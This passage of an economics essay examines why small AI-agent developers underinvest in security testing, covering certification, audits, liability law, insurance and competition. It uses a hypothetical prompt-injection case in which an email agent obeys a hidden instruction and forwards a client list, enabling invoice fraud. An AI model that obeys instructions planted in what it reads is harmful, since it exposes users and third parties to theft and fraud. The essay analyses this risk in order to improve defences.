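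A written policy gives buyers some information. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the published version of the original survey, found that startups with policies were more likely to seek expert advice and to look for more diverse data. But the funding results fit a general rule that signals work best when a careless seller would find them expensive to imitate. By that rule, the two friends and their buyers could learn more from an offer of $1,000 to anyone who gets the agent to forward a password-reset email than from a published page of principles. A builder whose agent is easily tricked couldn't afford to keep the offer open. The offer would persuade buyers only if they believed that skilled people had tried and that the company could pay.

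### Questionnaires and company audits

Business customers usually begin by sending the seller a security questionnaire, with questions such as how it encrypts data, who can read customer records, and what it would do after a break-in. Completing it takes a small seller some hours, and there is no fee. The weakness is that the seller supplies the answers, and buyers generally can't verify them easily. If a buyer also requested the full results of the latest prompt-injection test, with the date and version of the agent, the seller would find it harder to respond with a standard paragraph.

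Larger customers often also want a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's opinion on a company's general security controls. Chio, who runs the vendor-risk company Coverbase, writes that corporate purchasing teams demand the report and then investigate no further. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes a compliance seller's advertising campaign claiming that AI startups lose sales because they don't have the report. Both companies profit from worry about compliance, so their claims are weak evidence of how many sales depend on it, but they do suggest that having the report can help startups win sales.

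Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. The two friends could secure their servers, pass the audit, and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

ISO 42001, an international standard, comes closer to the subject, but it certifies how a company manages AI, not how its agent behaves. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 certification for AI-driven startups* puts the cost at $5,000 to $15,000 for a small startup, excluding the founders' time. TrustAI Consulting's *AI Governance FAQ* gives $15,000 to $50,000 or more for the audit alone, and at least another $50,000 for consultants. Both companies sell help with compliance, and TrustAI's estimate is aimed at larger clients. Forty users paying $20 a month bring in $9,600 a year, and even Sprinto's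 lowest figure is just over half of that. Sprinto also schedules the outside audit for the fourth month, when the friends' money runs out.

### What happened to trust seals

A certificate is evidence that an agent is safe only if safe agents have it more often than unsafe ones. Suppose half of all agents are safe, and 30% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones have a certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate can raise the probability that the agent is safe from 50% to 75%. If 20% of each group have it, the probability stays at 50%. If unsafe agents have it more often because their sellers are keener to get one, the probability falls below 50%.

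*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) documents a case of the last kind. Websites could pay TRUSTe, a private certifier, up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal to show visitors. Edelman compared lists of certified sites with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its programs gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on an isolated computer to look for spyware.

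Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman took popularity into account, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is below 5.4%, probably because it includes less popular sites. Edelman suggests that the first members were reputable and gave the seal a good name, and that less trustworthy sites could then benefit from it while users were slow to notice.

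TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a certifier can reject one applicant in eight and still attract unusually bad applicants. A stronger objection is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit the spyware or email volume that SiteAdvisor measured. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Although the rules were narrow, visitors who saw the seal probably took it as a general sign of safety, much as a customer might take a SOC 2 report as evidence about an agent.

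A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among its 287 certified sites (about 1%). With so few sites, though, its advantage over uncertified ones could be chance. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local business bureau with its own rules. It also had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. The careful checks made its seal more informative, but too few websites wanted to go through them.

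### Certification of agents

AIUC-1 is the best-known attempt to certify agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 requirements, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests.

Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against the standard, says that AIUC's team helps the applicant fix whatever is missing, then tests the working agent for prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and other failures. An auditor then examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the auditor reviews the code, settings and logs in actual use, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. These checks are much closer to what a buyer of the email agent needs to know than anything in a SOC 2 report.

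For a small seller, the time may be as hard to find as the fee. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by the customer-service agent company Fin, lists settling the scope and collecting evidence as stages before the technical tests and the final audit report. The two friends would have to do much of that work themselves, with about 17 weeks of money left. The audit is annual, and they would probably change their prompts, tools and model many times between audits. Quarterly retests help, but a product that changes every week can go through a dozen versions between retests.

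Large institutions have started to recognize the AIUC-1 standard. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that certified companies can now display a mark in a public registry that buyers use to compare cloud providers' security. In October 2026, the American accountants' association, the AICPA, joined AIUC in offering a broader review of the business risks of AI (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). A month later, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine, an established maker of accounting software, had been certified. If mainly established companies like BlackLine can afford the process, buyers may come to see an agent without a certificate as unsafe when its developer is just too small to afford one.

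AIUC-1 is too new to have a record showing whether certified agents cause less harm. A useful test would copy Edelman's method by running the same new attacks against certified agents and similar uncertified ones. Until somebody does that, buyers have to judge the standard by what it checks and by who has a reason to check carefully.

### Testers who need the seller's business

Zeltser doubts those reasons. AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent", so the seller decides which product, tools and data the audit covers. The seller also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat customers. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high.

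AIUC's founders say they would lose money on their own insurance if certified agents caused damage. That is a better incentive than TRUSTe had, since TRUSTe collected a fee for each certificate and bore no cost when a member misbehaved. But the incentive applies only to harm the insurance covers.

A recent dispute shows how the same pressure could affect ordinary company audits. Delve, a startup backed by Y Combinator, sold software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusations that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. If that is true, hundreds of companies may have relied on worthless reports. Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the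 opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations are unproven, but a startup in a hurry to close a sale has an obvious reason to prefer the fastest auditor, and its customers can't easily tell whether a fast audit included real checks.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compare this system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to repeat measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more honestly, and their factories then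 cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of competing for clients. It does show that how testers are hired and paid can change both their reports and the conduct of the firms they test.

### Review by directories and app stores

A directory of extensions could check each one once for everyone who installs it. That would take far less work than having thousands of buyers investigate separately, and it could be free for the extension's author. How much buyers can learn about an extension's safety from its listing depends entirely on how the directory checked it.

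A listing in the official MCP registry isn't evidence that a server works, let alone that it is safe. More than a third of the servers in Afsar's random sample from the registry didn't start. On ClawHub, a directory of extensions for OpenClaw, attackers published malicious ones.

Thorough review would take a lot of work. The MCP registry grew by 7,587 servers in 39 days, about 195 a day. If each review took an hour, the registry would need about 24 people working eight hours a day, weekends included, to keep up with new servers. Reviewing updates would take more people, because an extension that was harmless when reviewed can change the next day. Programs can do some of this work by scanning for known malicious code, stolen passwords or requests for unnecessary permissions. They are less reliable with a skill, whose dangerous part may be an ordinary English sentence telling the agent to send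 a file somewhere.

App stores face a similar difficulty with whole agents. A reviewer can check that the email agent asks for permission to read the inbox and has a privacy policy. But to find out whether it obeys instructions from strangers, the reviewer would have to send it hostile emails, and repeat the test after the builder changed the model.

The owner of a young directory also has an incentive to keep review light, because it needs outside developers and strict security puts them off. Anderson saw the same incentive in other software platforms. Anderson and Moore add that once a platform company dominates its market, it may impose more security than users need, partly to lock customers in. A small builder is therefore likely to face the least scrutiny on the newest platforms, where buyers also have the least experience to judge by.

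## Who pays when an untested agent does harm

Even when customers can't tell a tested agent from an untested one, a developer would have a reason to test if the people harmed by its agent could make the developer pay. Often they can't, and many of them never dealt with the developer at all.

### One failure and its victims

Suppose that Anna, a self-employed accountant, uses the two friends' email agent. An attacker sends her a message with a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys it by forwarding her client list and recent invoices. The attacker then writes to her clients in her name with new bank details. One of them, a small building firm, pays $30,000 into the wrong account. All the amounts are invented:

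| Who loses | How | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The building firm | Pays a false invoice | $30,000 |
| Anna | Loses the firm's business and spends 20 hours warning other clients | $7,000 |
| Anna's 30 other clients | Check their own payments | $1,800 |
| The two friends | Lose a year of Anna's subscription and spend two days on a patch | $1,840 |
| The model provider | Loses the fees from Anna's use | A few dollars |

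The friends bear less than 5% of the loss and Anna's clients bear 78%, although none of the clients chose the agent and most have probably never heard of it. The model provider earned a fraction of a cent from the request that leaked the list.

### What comes back to the builder

**Refunds** cover very little of the harm. If the friends refunded everything Anna had paid in a year, it would cost them $240.

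Customers often can't recover more than that under their contracts. Sellers of online software commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year, so Anna could recover at most $240 of her $7,000. Model companies usually limit what they owe builders in a similar way, and the friends therefore couldn't pass much of a large claim on to their supplier.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. A bank might insist on a higher cap on the seller's liability, compensation if the bank's own customers sue, and proof that the seller has insurance. It can also punish a failure without going to court, by cancelling its contract. If a startup has five customers who each pay $50,000 a year and two cancel after a leak, it loses $100,000 of annual revenue almost immediately. So a funded startup with a few big contracts may have more to fear from a failure than a solo seller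 with 500 small subscribers.

An unpaid author has no subscriptions to lose if the agent does harm. Open-source licenses also disclaim responsibility. The MIT license, one of the most common, supplies the code "as is" and excludes the author's liability for any damages.

**Courts** are the building firm's main hope, because it never agreed to the friends' terms and so isn't bound by the $240 cap. But it would usually have to prove that the friends' carelessness caused its loss, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The firm might find it easier to sue Anna, who could then recover almost nothing from the friends. Before it sues anyone, it has to discover that an agent leaked the invoices.

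ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

### Builders with little to lose

Even a victim who wins in court can collect only what the builder has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell shows that the threat of being sued therefore gives a poor builder, whom he calls judgment-proof, too little reason to take care. Somebody with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000.

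Suppose a builder with $50,000 has a 1% chance of causing $2 million of harm in the first year, and that $5,500 of testing would halve that chance. The expected saving is half a percent of whatever is at stake:

For society: 0.005 × $2,000,000 = $10,000

For the builder: 0.005 × $50,000 = $250

The testing is worth nearly twice its cost to society, but the builder would lose $5,250 by paying for it.

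A lack of money explains the missing tests here, though not because the builder can't afford them. If a foundation gave this builder $5,500 to spend freely, spending it on tests would still gain the builder less than $300. A grant would therefore help only if the builder had to spend it on testing. The cheapest tests are still worth running. If an afternoon of sending hostile emails costs $50 and halves the risk, it is worthwhile even for a builder with $50,000.

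The result also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a builder pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a builder who took reasonable care pays nothing. Shavell found that negligence gives people with few assets a stronger incentive, because taking care frees them from the whole claim instead of only making it less likely. If courts accepted the $5,500 of testing as reasonable care, it would save the builder 1% of what it could lose, twice as much as under strict liability:

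| Builder | Could lose | Saves by testing, strict liability | Saves by testing, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends with a small company | $50,000 | $250 | $500 |
| Solo seller with a house but no company | $400,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Startup with some money left | $800,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Newly funded startup | $3 million | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Large company | Billions | $10,000 | $20,000 |

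A $5,500 test is financially worthwhile for a builder with at least $1.1 million to lose under strict liability, or at least $550,000 under negligence. The large company and the newly funded startup therefore test under both rules, while the startup with $800,000 tests only under negligence.

The smallest builder can have more to lose than a larger one. The solo seller has more at stake than the two friends because a company normally protects its owners' savings and homes, though courts can still hold people responsible for their own negligence.

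The newly funded startup may look safer in the table than it is. It could have $3 million on the day of release and nothing by the time a court reaches a judgment. The typical failed company in the CB Insights data survived 22 months after last raising money, and a lawsuit can easily take longer. Losing a contract next month is a much stronger threat to the startup than a lawsuit.

Victims may also never sue, particularly if the builder has too little money to make suing worthwhile. If only one in ten victims brought a successful claim, even the large company would save just $1,000 under strict liability and would have no financial reason to spend $5,500, unless it feared for its reputation. A builder's wealth makes liability more effective only when victims can find out what happened and prove it.

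### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, addresses the problem of proof. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturers were careful. The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, extends this to software supplied as an online service. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026.

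The two friends would be manufacturers too, and their size doesn't exempt them. Several of the rules would make it harder for them to escape a claim:

- They can't exclude liability to an injured person in their terms of service.
- They answer for a component they integrated, such as the stranger's video-meeting extension, if it makes the agent defective.
- They remain responsible for faults in later updates, and for failing to issue a necessary security update, while they control the software.
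- If a claim is plausible, a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence. If they don't, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The defense depends on what anyone could have known, so builders can't use it just because they never looked for the defect. Prompt injection is well known, so the friends could hardly argue that nobody could have found it.

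However, the directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. None of the losses in Anna's case qualifies. The building firm isn't a natural person and lost only money. Anna's list was for work, and the attacker copied it without destroying it. If the agent had deleted the only copies of her family photos, she could claim compensation.

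Leaks and misdirected payments, two of the most likely ways for an email agent to do serious harm, therefore mostly stay under older rules. People can still bring claims under data-protection law, contracts and national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament in October 2026, with Socialists and Greens calling for new liability rules and the center-right opposing more regulation.

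Where the directive does apply, its strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a builder with $50,000 still can't lose more than $50,000. The directive lets countries set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or has closed, but it doesn't require these schemes or require builders to buy insurance.

The exemption for free and open-source software applies when somebody develops or supplies the software outside a commercial activity, which protects unpaid authors. Free software isn't always exempt, because a company can supply it as part of its business. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks a free download on a company's website would probably fall outside the exemption. An author who starts selling a weekend project would lose the exemption.

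Countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they may not weaken or strengthen its protection except where the directive allows. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. As of December 4, Austria had published a draft but had no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky.

The new directive's starting date creates an odd incentive to skip testing. If the two friends' Monday is December 7, 2026, launching that day would put the agent under the old directive, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Testing for three weeks first would put it under the new one. But courts may decide that the new rules apply to the agent once it gains later customers or is substantially changed, so an untested launch would be a poor way to avoid them.

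### Security and AI regulation

Direct safety regulation is another of Shavell's remedies. A regulator can demand precautions before anyone is hurt, and it can take a product off the market even if the builder cannot pay a fine.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make security testing a legal duty for builders of software and connected devices within its scope. From December 11, 2027, when the Act's main duties start, manufacturers will have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test their security regularly and provide updates.

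The Act's reporting rules already apply. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A two-person company could struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline, but the Act exempts small firms from fines for missing it.

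The email agent may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act entirely. The Act covers a manufacturer's servers when they support a product such as a phone app. If the friends offer the agent only through a website, it probably isn't a product in this sense. The Act's preamble refers to a separate directive on the security of cloud services, but that directive covers only medium-sized and larger providers. A two-person company that runs an agent for thousands of inboxes could therefore fall outside both sets of rules. Adding a small phone app could bring the app and the servers that support it under the Act.

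An extension that people download is more likely to be covered if its maker earns money from it. Under the Act's preamble, offering free software is commercial if the maker plans to sell other services through it. Accepting donations that exceed costs is also commercial, unless the maker doesn't intend to make a profit. Publishing regular releases doesn't make a project commercial. Foundations and companies that provide sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties.

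The EU's AI Act concentrates on the largest models and on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary email agent is probably not high-risk, though its builder may have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Stanciuc reports that amendments in 2026 delayed a core part of the Act. Small firms get simplified paperwork and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under official supervision.

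The Act's fines are also smaller for small firms. For most breaches, the maximum for a large company is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, while for a small firm it is the lower of the two. The friends' 40 users pay them $9,600 a year, so their maximum fine would be 3% of that, or $288. A fine that small wouldn't ruin them, but by itself it gives them almost no reason to spend thousands of dollars on compliance.

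American frontier-AI laws hardly apply to small agent developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of the largest models. A two-person team that rents a model and writes a harness for it doesn't train models on that scale. If the team's agent does harm, victims must rely on general law, such as state rules on negligence, contracts and defective products.

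### Insurance

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem either. In the example above, full cover for an untested agent would cost $20,000 a year if the insurer charged only the expected claims. The builder's own $50,000 is 2.5% of the possible loss, so only about $500 of the premium would protect the builder. The other $19,500 would pay for harm that the builder could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell found that people with few enough assets will rationally buy no cover, even if they dislike risk.

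Some insurers have also been withdrawing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that rules out almost any claim connected with AI. Ordinary business insurance may therefore not cover the agents a small developer sells.

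Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Armilla, a startup working through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, launched a policy in 2025 that covers legal claims arising when an AI product performs worse than expected. It assesses the product before insuring it, as does AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate.

That inspection is crucial if a government makes insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether a builder has tested, it can charge $20,000 for an untested agent and $10,000 for a tested one. The builder then saves $10,000 by spending $5,500, so testing pays. If the insurer can't tell whether the builder has tested, the builder pays the same either way and no longer risks its own $50,000. The saving from testing falls from $250 to nothing, and compulsory insurance makes the agent less safe.

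Insurers could probably observe agent testing well enough to adjust prices. They could send each agent a set of hostile emails, as researchers do, and charge more when more attacks succeed. As with certificates, the results would go out of date when the product changed, and a builder might tune the agent to pass the standard test.

Compulsory insurance would also be expensive for small builders. Even if they tested the agent, the friends in the example would pay $15,500 a year for tests and insurance, well above their $9,600 of revenue. They would have to raise prices, find more users, close, or make the agent less risky. If the agent only drafted replies and left users to send them, the premium should fall.

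It might be right for a builder to close if its agent's benefits are smaller than its costs, including expected harm. But some builders would close because they lacked cash, even though their products were worth having. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements can wrongly exclude people with few assets. Minimum asset rules are cruder than compulsory insurance, since a rule that every builder must have $2 million would exclude one who could easily pay the $10,000 of expected harm from a tested agent.

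### Whether liability and compliance drive out small builders

Businesses object that these laws will leave the market to large companies. The App Association's *New digital rules are here and so are more compliance burdens* (2024) argues that small app companies already face complex requirements and that the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive make the problem worse. The association represents app developers, so its objection is unsurprising, but its argument about paperwork is sound because a risk assessment, like testing, costs far more per user when a product has few users.

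Evidence from Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, supports the objection. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared when the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps then fell by about half. Some of the lost apps may have handled people's data carelessly, but probably not all of them did, and users lost products they would have valued.

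That study is about privacy rules, which require paperwork from a builder whether or not anything goes wrong. Liability depends on harm. A product with few users usually does less total harm, so its expected claims are smaller, while the cost of filling in a form stays the same. The GDPR result is therefore a better argument against heavy documentation for small builders than against making them pay for damage. Liability can still deter builders if they can't predict what a court will decide or can't buy insurance.

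Nobody yet knows how many small builders the new European laws will drive out, since one takes effect this month and most of the other a year from now. One example is Januschewsky, who runs a one-person business and considers the new product liability law more important for firms like his than the AI Act. He still plans to start testing his first public app, RockerMail, with outside users before Christmas.

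Governments can reduce paperwork without dropping safety duties. The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026 and announced a supporting standard on November 18 in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The EU is also offering small and medium-sized firms up to €30,000 each to prepare. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens EUR 11.5 mln subsidy tender to prepare SMEs*, the fund has €11.5 million, enough for about 383 full grants. These would help the firms that receive them a great deal, but most firms would get nothing.

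A free, standard set of attack tests would probably help the smallest developers more than a consultant's report. They could run the tests in an afternoon, and a court or insurer could check whether they had.

### Making model companies share the cost

Victims could also seek compensation from someone with more money. Shavell concluded that extending liability to others connected with the person who causes harm reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what that person does.

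Model companies have the assets to pay damages. The European Union's directive may already apply to them, because it covers makers of defective components, including digital services that a product needs in order to work. If an agent destroyed someone's private files, that person could sue both the builder and the model company, and recover the full amount from either if both were liable. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A model company could often plausibly argue that the harness was at fault, given how much the harness affected attack success in the tests by Bai and colleagues.

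If a small firm's software becomes part of a larger company's product, the directive also lets the larger company agree in the contract not to reclaim compensation from the small firm. The victim can still sue either company. The agreement gives the larger company a stronger reason to test the software before using it.

The threat of liability can drive suppliers out of a market, as it did with medical implants. In the 1980s, a small American company, Vitek, made jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont defended itself successfully, but it stopped supplying material for permanent implants, and other suppliers also pulled back. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. In 1998, Congress passed a law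 to protect the suppliers.

Model companies might respond the same way, by refusing to serve small developers or asking them for large deposits. They have more to lose than DuPont did, because they earn substantial revenue from developers. They can also do more to prevent harm. DuPont couldn't inspect every implant, but a model company processes each request from an agent and can look for signs of an attack.

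A narrower duty would fit that ability better than full responsibility for every agent. Once an agent that sends email or spends money passes, say, 1,000 users, the model company could run a standard attack test on it and limit its access until the builder fixes serious failures. The company could spread the cost of writing the test over all its developers. The two friends could still release on Monday to their first few hundred users, but they would find out whether their agent follows instructions from strangers before it grew much further.

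## Whether more competitors mean less security

In most industries that economists have studied, competition improves quality. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) cites studies of airlines, banks, hotels and legal services that all found better quality where firms had more rivals. People who worry about AI usually expect competition to make developers skip safety work to keep up. One reason AI might differ is that an airline passenger notices a bad flight, while the user of an email agent may not notice a security flaw until someone exploits it.

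### How rivals can lower security

Arrah-Marie Jo's paper on web browsers gives exact conditions under which more competitors lead to less security. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from search companies, which pay for the users browsers send them.

In Jo's model, n firms share a fixed number of users, counted as 1 in total, and everybody uses exactly one browser. A share B of users never switch. The others divide themselves among the firms in proportion to security, so a firm that provides security s_i, when all firms together provide S, gets s_i/S of them. Each user brings in revenue a. Security costs φs_i²/2, so doubling it quadruples the bill. If b_i is the firm's own share of users who never switch, its profit is

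a × [b_i + (1 − B) × s_i/S] − φs_i²/2

The firm adds security until the revenue from a little more equals its cost:

a(1 − B)(S − s_i)/S² = φs_i

All firms face the same choice and pick the same level s, so S = ns. Solving for s gives

s = √[(1 − B) × (a/φ) × (n − 1)/n²]

With a/φ set to 1, the formula gives these results:

| Firms | Security if all users respond to it | Security if a tenth respond | Share of revenue spent on security if all respond |
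|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 49.5% |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because everybody has to use its browser anyway. Security is highest with two firms and falls with each additional firm.

The last column shows that firms in a crowded market spend nearly half their revenue on security, compared with a quarter when there are two firms. But each of 100 firms has only a hundredth of the market's revenue, and security work costs the same however many users it protects. In this model, competition lowers security by making every firm small, which is also why testing was so expensive per user for the two friends.

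This makes it harder to separate competition from lack of money as causes. In Jo's model, a cash gift would not change security spending, because each firm already spends as much on security as is profitable. Cheaper security would help. If φ fell by half, security would rise by 41%, regardless of the number of firms.

The share of users who respond to security can matter more than the number of competing firms. Two firms provide about as much security when a tenth of users respond to it as 39 firms do when all users respond. If no users respond, firms provide no security, regardless of how many compete.

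### Do the assumptions fit agents?

Users of email agents mostly can't see how secure an agent is, so very few can respond to its security. Taken literally, the model then predicts almost no security in any market, however many competitors it has, so competition would be a poor explanation for why developers skip testing.

But users do respond to features they can see. If the formula is applied to features instead of security, firms in a crowded market spend nearly half their revenue on features and have less left for anything users can't see. Jo's model leaves this effect out because it has only one kind of quality, but for agents this effect is probably the more important one.

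The assumption that the market is fixed is also doubtful. Everyone who uses the web needs a browser, but most people can manage their own email without an agent. A builder with no rivals would therefore still have some reason to make its agent trustworthy, and new builders can bring in new customers. If the market's revenue grows in proportion to the number of firms, starting from a/φ = 1 with two firms, security *rises* from 0.50 with two firms to 0.67 with ten and 0.70 with a hundred. Jo's result depends on each new firm taking its users from the others.

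Competition can also lower prices. The two friends charge $20 a month, and a rival could charge $10. A builder who has to match that price has less money for tests, even if their customers care about security.

In Jo's formula, all firms choose the same level of security because b_i drops out. A firm with many captive users leaves fewer users for anyone to win, so its small rivals also invest less in security. Jo applies the formula to the dominant firm, but the prediction for its small competitors is just as relevant to agents.

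### What happened with browsers

Jo tested the theory on 586 security flaws that browser makers learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016. Makers took an average of 100 days to patch a flaw after learning of it. With one fewer competing browser, the patch came about five days sooner. The estimate accounts for the flaw's type and severity, the software's age, differences between makers, and a general trend toward faster patches.

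The number of browsers with more than 0.5% of the market varied only between four and eight. Going from eight to four would speed up a patch by about 20 days, but we can't infer much from such a narrow range about a market with a hundred agents.

Having fewer rivals seemed to help less when the flaw was in a dominant browser, one with at least 40% or 50% of the market. The evidence for this is weak, because the effect was statistically significant in a regression designed for counts but not in an ordinary one, and only 13% of the flaws were in a browser with 40% or more of the market.

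The main result has weaknesses too. About three quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, which makes this largely a study of Microsoft. All browsers faced the same number of competitors in any given quarter, so the 586 flaws provide at most 40 separate observations of the market. Another change over the same period, such as in the size of Microsoft's security team, could explain the five-day difference.

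Other differences were larger. Mozilla repaired flaws in Firefox about 25 days sooner than Microsoft repaired similar ones in Internet Explorer. Vendors repaired flaws almost 50 days sooner when the flaws became public on schedule instead of late. But some of that gap may exist because prompt repairs led to on-schedule publication, since at least one of the research programs that supplied the data published flaws once the vendor had repaired them.

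The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses patches from 2009 to 2018 and also concludes that vendors in more concentrated markets can respond faster, but less so when one vendor becomes excessively dominant. The five-day estimate comes from the 2017 draft.

Faster patches don't necessarily make a concentrated market safer, because each flaw reaches more people. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says large browser makers can pay for big security teams that hundreds of small ones might not be able to afford, but widespread use of one product creates a single point of failure. Jo's example is the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which affected only Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but Windows ran on 87% of desktops and many owners hadn't installed it.

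In a market of many small agents, a flaw in any one of them would affect fewer users, unless other agents share the code that contains it.

### When rivals share a flaw

Economists can also use shared code to measure competition. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors repaired a flaw depending on how many other vendors had the same one. They found that vendors responded both to direct rivals and to companies in other markets that shared the flaw. Two of the four economists, Arora and Telang, also helped build the sell-first, fix-later model described earlier.

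An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimates two separate effects. Competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because users could compare vendors and punish the slow ones. The threat of disclosure, the risk that another vendor's patch reveals the flaw to attackers, brought it forward by about 24 days.

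Suppose the two friends and a rival use the same faulty video-meeting extension. If the rival repairs its agent in two days and the friends take a month, customers can see the difference. Attackers also have four weeks to use what they learned from the rival's patch against the friends' agent.

The two studies measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict Jo's. Jo counted every browser in the market. A new browser takes users from the others, but people can compare how quickly vendors fix a particular flaw only if their browsers share it. The shared-flaw study counted vendors that users could compare directly. It also covered many kinds of software over a shorter period, from 2000 to 2003.

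One result in the 2005 version supports Jo's explanation. A vendor with 10% more sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner, as one would expect if a larger customer base justifies more security work. If sales were the cause, and the relationship held for large changes, a rival that halved a vendor's sales would delay the vendor's patches by about 18 days. If the rival also shared the vendor's flaws, being compared with it would bring the vendor's patches forward by 52 days. Competition could therefore reduce the money available for security and still lead to faster patches.

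Both studies measured repairs after release. In the sell-first, fix-later model, vendors that patch well have a reason to release earlier with more bugs, so competition could make vendors patch faster but also release worse first versions. Jo's data also include only flaws that the vendor eventually repaired, so similar data on agents would omit flaws left unrepaired when a builder abandons an agent.

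For agents, the pressure from shared flaws should be strongest in frameworks and extensions, where a flaw can have a public name and a known repair date. It should be weaker for prompt injection. Whether a hostile email works depends on each agent's model, prompts and harness, so customers have no common flaw to compare builders on.
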